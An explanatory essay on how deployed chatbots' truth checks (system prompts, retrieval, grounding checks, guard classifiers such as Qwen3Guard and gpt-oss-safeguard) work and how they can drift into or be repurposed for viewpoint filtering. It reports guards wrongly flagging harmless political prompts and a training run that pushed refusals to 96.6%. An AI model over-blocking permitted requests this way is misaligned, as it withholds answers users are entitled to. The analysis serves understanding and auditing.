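# Truth checking and viewpoint filtering in deployed language models: shared tools, documented cases and audits

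## What do the truth-checking parts of a deployed language model do?

A language model is a computer program that writes text a piece at a time, using statistical patterns in a large body of earlier writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are well-known products built on such models. The operator of a product (the company that runs it) may be the developer that trained the model or a business customer, such as a bank, that rents the model and offers it under its own name. Either way, the operator usually adds software that looks up documents, compares the model's draft answer with them, and blocks or rewrites whatever fails the check. Much of this software is meant to keep false statements from reaching users.

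Operators have reason to want truth checking. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots picked the right answer from five options 88.1% of the time. On one day in April, the researchers also asked that day's questions without the options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70 or 71%, depending on the grader. In a European Broadcasting Union study (EBU, 2025), journalists at public broadcasters read more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots and found major accuracy problems in 20% and a significant problem of some kind in 45%.

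Accuracy may be worse on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but this figure is less useful because it counts a wrong date and a slanted answer together. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports better results. The British fact-checking charity tested several chatbots on 22 questions, and none repeated the core misinformation around sensitive civic topics, though they repeatedly presented outdated rules or figures as current. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the studies are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than to how often they make them today.

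### One question on its way through

Take a question from the February test: what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India? A BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, recounts how one chatbot handled it. The search brought back an English-language industry site with the widely circulated figure of 10–12%, and the chatbot answered 10%. (Both numbers may be defensible; the two sources differ in scope and date.)

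A question like this can meet the following parts. Products differ in which of them they have and in the order they run them.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The conversation so far and any documents | A search query or a draft answer | Developer |
| System prompt | Nothing; it is fixed text | Instructions and facts for the model | Operator |
| Search step | A query | Ranked pages | Search supplier; the operator can allow or block sites |
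| Grounding check | Documents, question, draft | Scores, or a corrected draft | The vendor builds it; the operator picks documents and threshold |
| Guard classifier | The request, the draft, or both | A label: allowed or not | Whoever writes its rules, developer or operator |

Regulators stand outside this chain, but a law or an official order can tell any of these companies what to set.

The developer trains the language model in two broad steps. First it adjusts the model until it predicts text well. Then it tunes the model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the developer trains the reward model to reproduce those judgments, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. This second step can introduce a preference for well-sourced answers, but also the raters' dislike of some opinion,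 which logs of later conversations will not show.

When Suzgun and colleagues switched web search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The events in the questions happened after every model's training data ended, so many of the correct answers without search were presumably informed guesses among the five options.

The model receives a system prompt before the user's question. The operator writes this text and places it at the start of every conversation, where users normally can't see it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows how much truth-checking an operator can do in plain sentences. It supplies information about events after the model's training cutoff, such as the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 under US export controls. For over-the-counter children's medicines, it instructs the model to find the product's label and check it against an official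 copy, for instance on DailyMed, a US government database. If the model can't find a label, it must not give a dose from memory.

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, recalls that an older system prompt had to state that Donald Trump was president. The model's training data ended too early to settle the matter and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, so without that sentence the model would output that he was not president. Anthropic removed the sentence once the training data was recent enough. An operator can easily correct this kind of error by adding a sentence to the prompt.

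Outsiders can read only some system prompts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions it uses with search on. Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts. The sailors question needs a search, so the system prompt that applied would not be public.

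The next part is retrieval, which fetches documents. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for business customers, describes the steps. When a question depends on recent or changing facts, the model writes a search query, and the service runs it and returns pages. These two steps can repeat before the model writes an answer with citations. In the manual's example, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and supports its answer with a short extract from it. The system prompt can make searches more or less frequent, and a customer can supply a list of either sites to allow or sites to block. An earlier edition of the manual adds that a single request can narrow the list set for a whole organisation but cannot widen it.

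Publishers also affect which sources a model cites. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, and differences in which companies respect them, explain the gap as much as search quality does.

Retrieval grounding means having the model base its answer on fetched documents, and the choice of documents largely determines the result. Of 1,497 wrong answers in the February test, 38.8% came from searches that found nothing adequate, and 32.7% came from a relevant source with different details, as with the sailors. The model misread the right source in 3.3% of cases, and its own reasoning or prior beliefs overrode the retrieved evidence in 8.2%. Three language models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them, so the finer percentages are approximate, but retrieval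 problems lead by enough to remain the main cause despite that disagreement.

The draft answer, 10%, now goes to the grounding check, if the product has one, which tests only whether the supplied documents support the draft. Microsoft built its version on a language model tuned to judge whether a source document entails a claim, refutes it or is neutral on it. The version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns separate scores for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, because the source contradicts it. "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score, because it answers a different question. The check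 is also meant to catch errors that a customer could easily miss, such as a bank's chatbot presenting the 23.99% charge for late credit-card payments as the charge for transactions.

The check would catch nothing in the sailors example, because the draft agrees with the English-language site and should pass. A draft with the BBC's 7% would presumably fail, because the only document on hand has a different number. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* can also rewrite the draft to fit the source. Given a document with the right date, it changes the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066, but it would presumably also replace a correct date with a wrong one if the document had the wrong date. Microsoft leaves it to customers to make sure that their sources are accurate and current. By default, the AWS check marks down anything that the source does not state, including reasonable inferences.

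The last part is the guard classifier, a model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and not allowed according to written rules called the policy text. Shipping statistics aren't prohibited, so the sailors example is allowed. When a guard classifier flags something, the system doesn't always refuse. Anthropic, for example, redirects some requests made to its Fable models, on topics such as cybersecurity, to the less capable Opus 5. At Fable 5's launch, the company acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. A guard classifier need not consider whether an answer is true, so it can rightly block an accurate recipe for a nerve agent and allow a wrong date for the Battle of Hastings.

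The user then sees the answer, a corrected answer, or a stock message that the operator wrote in advance. The operator also gets details of the check. For a grounding check, AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists these as the type of check, the score, the threshold, and whether the check blocked the answer. The same product also lets a customer ban whole topics, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, so a user who receives the stock message may be unable to tell whether the draft lacked support or touched a banned topic.

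### Thresholds and two kinds of mistake

The system blocks an answer if its score, between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold that someone has chosen. AWS accepts thresholds from 0 to 0.99 (a threshold of 1 would block everything) and uses 0.7 in its example, so an answer scoring 0.69 fails. AWS suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing finance application, because such a business tolerates little inaccuracy.

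Raising a truth check's threshold blocks more false answers but also more true ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, of which 900 are true and 100 false. At a threshold of 0.7, the check blocks 80 of the false answers and 45 of the true ones. The 20 false answers that get through are false negatives. The 45 blocked true answers are false positives, a term that also covers legitimately contested statements that a tool treats as false. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9 to catch more false answers, the check blocks 95 of them, but it also blocks 180 true ones, which are now nearly two thirds of everything it blocks. Users will complain about the five false answers that still get through, but not about the 180 blocked true ones, because they never see them.

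### Checking facts and removing views

All of this is truth verification as long as the tool checks whether evidence supports a statement, and blocks, corrects or flags the statement if it does not. Viewpoint filtering blocks, softens or omits content because of the position it takes, whether or not it is true. The two are easy to tell apart in the sailors example, but harder to tell apart when a claim is contested, meaning that informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence or that the claim rests partly on values. Claims about whether a higher minimum wage does more harm than good are an example. An operator who blocks one answer as "unsupported" may be applying a standard of evidence or taking a side, and the stock message will be the same either way.

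In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic instructs Claude to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, and to add no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested. The rule seems sensible, but it only works after a person or a model has decided what is settled and what is contested.

An accuracy tool can come to filter viewpoints by design or by accident. Repurposing is deliberate, as when a company adds its critics' websites to a block list because they are critics, and calls them unreliable. Drift occurs when an accuracy tool comes to suppress a view without anyone having decided that it should. The 45 true answers that the check blocked at 0.7 may be scattered over every subject, in which case the tool makes mistakes but doesn't suppress a particular view. But if 40 of them report one side of the minimum-wage argument, perhaps because the documents on file come mostly from the other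 side, the tool is suppressing a view, even though everyone who works on it may sincerely believe that it only checks facts. The Hindi case is partly similar. It displaced a local figure rather than an opinion, but nothing in the study suggests that any of the companies set out to prefer English sources.

The user can't tell repurposing from drift by reading an answer, because the same sentence is missing either way. An investigator might be able to, because repurposing involves a decision, which may be recorded in a prompt, a block list or an email, while drift may leave only a pattern across thousands of answers. Any part from the reward model to the guard classifier could have removed the missing view, so the investigator would also have to establish which one did and on what grounds.

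## Which of these parts can also filter viewpoints?

Nearly all of these parts can filter viewpoints, but they differ in what the operator has to change. The plain-text parts are the quickest to change. A system prompt that supplies the president's name can also contain an instruction never to criticise the president, and a block list that keeps a scam site out of the search results can also keep out a newspaper. How guard classifiers and grounding checks can filter viewpoints needs more explanation, because vendors present them as tests of safety or accuracy and their outputs look like measurements.

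### Classifiers that read their rules when they run

The older way to build a guard classifier is to label thousands of examples as allowed or not under written rules, then train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the rules themselves. It infers a boundary from the examples, so changing the rules requires new labels and retraining.

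OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative. The model takes a policy written by the operator and the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI had trained an earlier, internal version by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks, so it learned, roughly, to apply whatever rules it receives. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews, and says the model can also label content for purposes other than safety.

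An operator whose policy is "Flag any answer that misstates the current legal minimum wage" can get a viewpoint filter by changing it to "Flag any answer that argues against raising the minimum wage". The change doesn't require collecting examples or retraining the model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard to screen citizens' written opinions for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that processes it. A description of an unwelcome opinion could have gone in the same prompt. inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b* also accepts an optional policy text at run time.

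How well does it work? In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. The larger model managed 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general-purpose model. These numbers sound worse than they are. To take an invented case, a model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only about 47% of the time. On two public test sets, both models had F1 scores of about 83% and 79–80%. (F1 is a single number that combines how many of the flagged items deserved it with how many of the deserving items the classifier caught.)

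OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models, which are also slow and expensive to run. For its internal version, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the operator's policy, so investigators shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why the model flagged something.

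Using such a classifier to check truth is also difficult because a policy that tells it to flag falsehoods doesn't specify which statements are false. OpenAI found that, without web access, the larger model answered 14.2% of questions correctly and 82.2% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. Judging a written statement may be easier than answering a question from memory, but it's hard to see this model as a fact-checker. The operator could add the relevant facts to the policy, but the classifier would then enforce the operator's version of the facts.

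A policy aimed at an opinion mostly avoids this problem, because a classifier can recognise that an answer opposes a higher minimum wage without any information about the effects of minimum wages. This kind of classifier is therefore probably better at filtering views than at checking truth. One advantage is that the policy is written down, so an investigator who obtains it can read what the operator asked for and run the same text on new cases to see what it catches.

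### Classifiers with the rules trained in

Qwen3Guard comes from Qwen, the language-model team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Its technical report (Qwen, 2025) lists nine categories of harm, from violence to copyright violation. One category, "Politically Sensitive Topics", is defined more narrowly than its name suggests. It covers deliberately creating or spreading information about government actions, historical events or public figures that is "demonstrably untrue" and risks deceiving the public or causing social harm. Under this definition, neither an opinion about a government nor a true but embarrassing fact should qualify.

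China legally requires AI providers to restrict certain political content, which may partly explain the category. But guards outside China also cover falsehood. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a "Misinformation" category for demonstrably false claims, including claims about health, science and elections.

Whether Qwen3Guard follows its definition depends on how Qwen trained it. The training data was 1.19 million prompts and responses, some with human labels and others synthetic. Language models wrote many of the prompts from seed examples and keywords for each category. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled material, with a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference. The voted safety labels scored well on a human-labelled validation set, with an F1 above 0.9, but that score measures only whether the safety level is right, not the category. Qwen3Guard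 therefore learned what counts as a political falsehood largely from the majority vote of other Qwen models.

Qwen also generated pairs of similar sentences so that the classifier wouldn't rely on irrelevant wording. For example, pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" should teach it to ignore "how to make" and focus on the thing being made. Focusing on the subject is sensible for bombs but not for political falsehoods, where a useful pair would consist of a true and a false statement about the same event. The classifier could learn to separate those only by learning facts about the event, and it would need to recall the correct facts for every other event too.

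Qwen3Guard receives definitions of the severity levels, a list of category names and the conversation, but no documents to check a statement against. The published instructions omit the category definitions, so the words "demonstrably untrue" are missing from the classifier's input. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* explains that operators needn't write the instructions themselves, because they are built into the model's chat template, the standard wrapper that software puts around each conversation. If the classifier marks a sentence about a massacre as politically sensitive, it may be drawing on information about the massacre from its training, or the sentence may only resemble others that the Qwen models labelled as unsafe. The output is the same two lines either way, a severity level and a category.

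Qwen uses three severity levels: safe, unsafe and controversial. It defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. To find such content, the team split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one strict and one loose, by using different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on, and the team marked an item as controversial when the strict and loose classifiers gave it conflicting labels.

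In practice, the label means that two classifiers disagreed, not that informed people do. Both classifiers could rate a view that divides economists "unsafe", and they could disagree about a harmless sentence with odd wording. The operator chooses whether to treat the middle level as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching modes takes no retraining, and an operator in strict mode blocks content partly because its harmfulness is in dispute.

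#### What the political category catches

Qwen tested the category on an in-house Chinese set of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses on politically sensitive topics. On the prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 scores ranged from 71 to 89, depending on its size and mode, while guards from Meta, Google, Nvidia and others scored between 6 and 48. The other guards may be bad at spotting political falsehoods in Chinese, or the test set may count as harmful much content that their developers never meant to prohibit. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the test items and their labels.

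Two independent studies offer some evidence. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guard classifiers on 665 prompts from a Taiwanese data set, about 530 of which local annotators had judged safe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One of the political prompts asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its possible implications for relations across the Taiwan Strait. This is a request for analysis and contains nothing demonstrably untrue. Strict mode had roughly three times the false positive rate of loose mode.

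Eighteen prompts is a small number, and the researchers, who work for a Taiwanese telecoms company, were promoting their own classifier. Still, it would be surprising for politics to dominate the mistakes this heavily if the category caught only falsehoods. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had the highest false positive rate in the same test, 7%. Chu and colleagues had given it a policy written for Meta's Llama Guard, so the policy's wording may have caused some of those errors.

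The other study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran three guards on 257,210 English sentences from the open web that simpler filters had let through. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard did not label safe, 22.8% fell under "Politically Sensitive Topics", its second-largest category. That is under 1% of all the sentences, so the classifier isn't flagging everything political. The study did not check whether the flagged sentences were false, which would be the most direct test of the definition.

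One of its examples shows that non-Chinese guards also flag partisan text. All three guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners under the guise of asylum to gain voters. An annotator would have kept the sentence because removing it would lose a political point of view. The sentence makes a factual accusation and expresses an attitude, and a fact-checker with documents might well reject the accusation. But these guards had no documents, and the verdict "unsafe" doesn't show whether they flagged the sentence for the accusation, the hostility towards migrants or just the topic.

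Stranisci and colleagues also report that annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guards flagged. I wouldn't rely on that number, because the annotators were two students deciding whether to delete text from training data, and the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the tools disagreed.

#### Retraining a guard, and training with one

To make a classifier like Qwen3Guard filter something new, someone has to relabel examples and retrain it. This is more work than editing a sentence, but it isn't very hard. Chu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts, using one workstation with a single graphics card. The share of unsafe prompts it caught rose from 56% to 94%, and its false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts did nearly as well. They wanted to fit the guard to Taiwanese slang and politics,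 which seems reasonable. A party or ministry with a thousand labelled examples of an opinion it disliked could presumably use the same method. Qwen publishes Qwen3Guard's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under a licence that lets anyone modify them, and its public page for the smallest version has shown more than 1.3 million downloads in a month.

A developer can also use a guard classifier as a reward model during training, which changes the language model itself. Qwen tried this on a small model. In one version, the model received a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard rated both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise, with "controversial" counting as not safe. On a test set made up mostly of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate (with its reasoning mode off) rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Qwen then added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, which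 cut the refusal rate to 5.3%. Nearly all of the safety gain remained according to one of the two models Qwen used to judge safety, and about three quarters according to the other.

The experiment shows how strongly a model will adapt to whatever the guard accepts, but it isn't evidence that Qwen trained political views out of any model, because the training requests came from a collection of harmful prompts. If the guard marks down a lawful opinion, the developer's penalty for refusing may not keep that opinion in the model's answers, because the model can avoid a refusal by giving a bland answer that leaves it out. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filter in the provider's own service affects only that service, while a restriction in the model's weights is carried into every copy that other companies download and build on. Those companies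 may never have seen the guard that produced the restriction.

### Grounding checks

A grounding check can become a viewpoint filter without being modified. It compares the draft only with the supplied documents, so changing the documents can change the score even if the facts haven't changed.

In an invented example, two organisations run the same chatbot with the same grounding check and a threshold of 0.7. One is a small-business association. Its reference corpus, the documents the check compares answers against, consists mainly of studies that find job losses after minimum-wage rises. The other is a trade union, whose corpus consists mainly of studies that find little or no loss. A user asks each chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment among young workers.

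| Draft answer | Score against the association's corpus | Score against the union's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| "It reduces employment among young workers." | 0.9: passes | 0.2: blocked |
| "It has little or no effect on their employment." | 0.2: blocked | 0.9: passes |

The check has worked correctly all four times, passing the answers that the documents on file support and blocking those they don't. Neither organisation needs to have lied, and every study in both collections could be honest work. But the association's members will see only one answer and the union's members only the other, and both organisations can truthfully report that they block unsupported statements.

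In this sense, a grounding check inherits the viewpoint of its corpus. The check passes what the documents support, and on a contested claim, different honestly written documents support different answers, so whoever chooses the documents largely chooses which answers pass. Leaving the first answer out of the union's corpus may be enough to make it fail, even if no document argues against it, because the check marks down statements that the source doesn't contain. An operator could remove a view from the chatbot's answers by deleting the documents that express it, without changing the threshold or writing any rule about the view.

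The argument has little force where competent sources agree, since almost any decent collection of reference works will give the same date for the Battle of Hastings. Careful wording can also help where sources disagree. "Several studies find job losses" is a claim about the literature, and it can pass alongside "other studies find none" if the corpus contains both kinds of study. AWS evaluates all the supplied documents together, so an operator can include both sides. It's less clear what score the unqualified claim "It reduces employment" should get when half the documents support it and half contradict it.

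One-sided corpora can also be reasonable. A bank wants its chatbot to describe the bank's own fees, and a church that offers a chatbot on its doctrine presumably wants answers from its own teachings. Users of such products can usually tell whose documents they are getting. It becomes a problem when an operator presents a check against a chosen collection as a check against the facts. The word "hallucination" in the vendors' manuals makes this easy, since AWS applies it to any answer that scores below the threshold, including a true statement that is missing from the documents.

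### Several filters in one product

Many operators set up these tools together. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the AWS product that contains the grounding check, lets a customer combine several kinds of filter in a single "guardrail". AWS's *Create your guardrail* gives example uses for most of these filters. The last column below gives invented examples of how a customer could use the same setting to filter a viewpoint.

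| Filter | What the customer supplies | AWS's example | The same setting aimed at a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied topics | A description of a topic | Illegal investment advice | Criticism of a government's housing policy |
| Word filters | Exact words or phrases | Profanity; competitors' names | The name of a protest movement |
| Grounding check | Documents and a threshold | Answers that depart from the retrieved passages | Documents from one side of a dispute |
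| Automated reasoning checks | A document of rules | Recommending only products in stock | A contested claim written as a rule |

The product also has content filters for hate, insults, sexual material, violence and misconduct. AWS defines these categories and customers can adjust only the strength of each filter, so the filters are harder to use against viewpoints.

Denied topics and word filters don't test whether a statement is true. If a bank adds a competitor's name to a word filter, the filter will block a sentence saying that the competitor charges less, even if that is true. Few people would object to a bank doing this in its own app. More would object to the same two settings in a chatbot that a ministry offers to the public, but AWS's software can't detect which kind of operator is using it. Selling these filters together with hallucination checks is convenient for ordinary customers,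 who have many different things to block. It also means that an operator can accurately say it uses a product with hallucination checks while most of the blocking comes from a list of banned words.

The automated reasoning checks are presented in the language of mathematical proof. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how they work. The customer uploads a document that contains rules, such as the conditions for an employee benefit. The software extracts variables and logical rules from it and produces a report on how faithfully they represent the document. The customer then tests and corrects the result. When the chatbot later drafts an answer, language models translate it into the same variables, and a logical procedure determines whether it is consistent with the rules.

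The procedure proves that a statement contradicts the customer's rules, though AWS describes this as detecting "factually incorrect statements". If the rules grant employees parental leave after a year, the check can show that an answer that gives it after six months is inconsistent with them, which is very useful to the employer. If a customer managed to upload the rule "an increase in the minimum wage reduces employment", the check could prove just as rigorously that the opposite answer is invalid, even though the rule itself is contested.

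The tool is awkward to use for filtering viewpoints. It works best with unambiguous rules, and most political argument doesn't consist of them. It returns findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them. It also doesn't check anything the variables don't capture. In AWS's example, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might be found valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

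### Checks that are harder to bend

Some checks are hard to reuse for filtering viewpoints because their results don't depend on anyone's choice of documents or labels. Arithmetic is the clearest example. If a chatbot writes that a rise from £10 to £12 an hour is a 25% increase, a calculator will give 20%, whether a union or an employers' association uses it. To favour one side, the operator would have to make the check give wrong answers, and anyone with a calculator could expose that.

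Checking a quotation is almost as robust. The software checks whether the quoted words appear in the original speech or paper. An operator could supply a doctored original, but other people usually have copies to compare. However, the check can confirm only that a minister said wages would rise by 5%, not that they did. It also won't detect that the chatbot left out the minister's next sentence, which partly retracted the claim.

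Proof-checking programs can confirm that each step of a formal mathematical argument follows from the ones before it, and anyone can rerun the check. They are neutral as long as people accept the starting assumptions. This is rarely a problem in pure mathematics, but disputes in economics or history are often about the assumptions themselves, and a proof checker is then in the same position as the AWS tool with the minimum-wage rule.

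Even if an operator can't alter a check's results, it can filter viewpoints by choosing which answers to check. For example, it might run the arithmetic check only on answers that favour a higher minimum wage and leave the other side's percentages unchecked. Every correction would be right, but the chatbot would still make one side look careless with numbers. An investigator who re-ran the check's calculations would find nothing wrong, and would have to look at which answers the operator had sent to the check.

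## Where does correcting a falsehood end and suppressing a contested view begin?

Psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have argued about this boundary for years, mostly in connection with fact-checking and social media. Their answers differ partly because they have different kinds of statement in mind, so it helps to try each answer on the same four:

- "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1065" (a false date).
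- "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment among young workers" (a disputed causal claim).
- "Youth unemployment will be higher in two years than it is now" (a prediction).
- "A higher minimum wage is worth having even if some young people lose their jobs" (a value judgement).

### Lies and honest disagreement

Many misinformation researchers hold that people can often tell falsehoods from good-faith disagreement, and that democratic debate depends on their doing so. They also think some disputes have no factual answer. One of their examples is the dispute over COMPAS, software that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for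 both groups. Both sides were right, but when two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score can't satisfy both standards of fairness, so people have to decide which matters more.

These researchers do think an investigator can establish deliberate deception, because liars sometimes leave evidence that they knew the truth. Tobacco companies' internal documents show that they knew smoking was linked to lung cancer while they publicly disputed it. In November 2020, Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani called the presidential election "an absolute fraud" in front of reporters. Ten days later, he told a federal judge, "This is not a fraud case." Lawyers can be punished for misleading a court, so what he told the judge is probably the better guide to what he thought he could prove.

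Evidence of insincerity is about the speaker, whereas a truth check usually examines only a sentence. Someone who types the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings is almost certainly not lying, but a chatbot should still correct the date. Suppose leaked emails showed that a restaurant lobby campaigned on the claim that minimum-wage rises cost jobs, while privately concluding that they don't. The emails would prove that the lobby lied, but not that the claim is false, and economists who sincerely believe it would have as good a case as before. Predictions and value judgements can be insincere too, but exposing this doesn't show what will happen to unemployment or whether higher wages are worth the lost jobs.

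Most falsehoods are honest mistakes, so proof of lying can't be the general boundary between correcting a falsehood and suppressing a contested view. It can still justify discounting a source, and it can show that a controversy exists mainly because someone paid for it, as with tobacco.

### Who labels a statement as misinformation

Yee, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science* that misinformation isn't simply false information. Yee examined how researchers build classifiers to detect it. The labels usually come from a small, unrepresentative group, such as journalists, academics or paid crowd workers. One team that classified images on the Chinese platform Weibo relied partly on Xinhua, China's state news agency. These classifiers often score above 90% on the usual measures, but a high score shows only that they reproduce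 their labellers' judgments.

Yee also argues that what counts as misinformation depends on a community's values and on what its members want from information. Fact-checkers have often called the statement "COVID-19 vaccines are ineffective" false, but a person who gives great weight to a rare, severe side effect might consistently decide against a vaccine and express that decision in those words. Yee cites a survey of 4,407 people in four countries, in which falsity was only one part of what people meant by "misinformation" and 69% described it as information designed to mislead.

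If so, statistical accuracy isn't enough to justify a classifier. Yee proposes that the labellers should represent the people the classifier affects, that those people should consent to it as far as possible, and that its results should fit both their values and the best available theories. A developer might require a majority in each affected group to agree with the results, or give more weight to a group in danger, such as the Rohingya in Myanmar.

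The argument works well for the value judgement about the minimum wage. If every labeller is an employer, the classifier may learn to treat the union's position as an error, and including labellers from both sides would help. The argument works badly for the date of the battle. Yee accepts that in an isolated community where everyone believes in astrology, a classifier could validly label criticism of astrology as misinformation. By the same reasoning, a community that unanimously believed in 1065 could validly flag 1066. Yee would change the verdict if the classifier affected outsiders, or if some members disagreed because the belief had harmed them, as bloodletting harmed patients in the eighteenth century, but the date of a battle doesn't depend on who is affected by it.

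The vaccine example also combines two claims. A chatbot can correct the claim that a vaccine doesn't reduce severe illness and leave the user to weigh the side effects. Operators could avoid much of the difficulty by dropping the word "misinformation" and asking only whether evidence supports a particular claim. They would still have to decide which claims to check and how much evidence to require. Yee's case for involving outsiders is most convincing for those decisions.

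### Several claims, one verdict

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accuse fact-checkers of assuming that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for political debate. They object in particular to treating a statement containing several facts as one fact, and to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events could have happened.

A well-known reversal illustrates both objections. *How reliable are fact check sources*, from the political news site IVN, questions fact-checkers' objectivity by recalling that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" as true in 2008, then made it the Lie of the Year in 2013. The reversal may be partly explained by the promise itself, which in 2008 was partly a description of a proposal and partly a forecast of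 what would happen to people's insurance. "True" may have been a fair verdict on the description, which a fact-checker could compare with Obama's published plan, but nobody could yet judge the forecast.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised and had drawn examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, which undermined their complaint about selective evidence. Amazeen also presented a study that found a high level of consistency in fact-checking, and argued that fact-checking is needed as long as politicians and others engage in clear deception. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this consistency as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between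 verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes.

Uscinski is right that agreement alone proves little. If ten fact-checkers all rate the unemployment forecast "false" today, they agree on something none of them can know. But agreement is better evidence when the people who agree have different politics or have worked from different records. Some causal claims are also beyond reasonable dispute. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer has been conclusive for decades, so the grammatical form of a statement can't show whether it is open to correction.

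Giving a single verdict on a statement that contains several claims is a problem for software as well as journalists. Suppose a chatbot drafts this sentence: "The last rise took the minimum wage to £12, it cost thousands of young people their jobs, and the next one will cost more." An official document can settle whether the figure was £12, but the claim about jobs needs studies, and the claim about the next rise is a forecast. If the real figure was £11.80 and a grounding check gives the whole draft one low score, the operator may block the sentence, and the user will lose a causal argument that nobody has refuted. Splitting the draft into separate claims would avoid this, but it takes more work, and a bad split can remove the context that made a claim true.

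### Correcting and silencing

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument against suppressing even false opinions. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, since the opinion may be true. It may also be partly true, and even an entirely false opinion makes people remember why they believe the opposite. To the objection that people must act on beliefs that could be wrong, Mill replied that it is reasonable to rely on a belief that has survived every chance to refute it, but that this doesn't justify taking those chances away.

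Mill wrote that in mathematics there is nothing to be said for the wrong side of a question. The date of the Battle of Hastings is almost as settled. If a chatbot replaces 1065 with 1066 and cites a source, the user can still dispute the correction. But a chatbot that blocks a claim about young workers' jobs removes an argument that the opposite view needs to be tested against.

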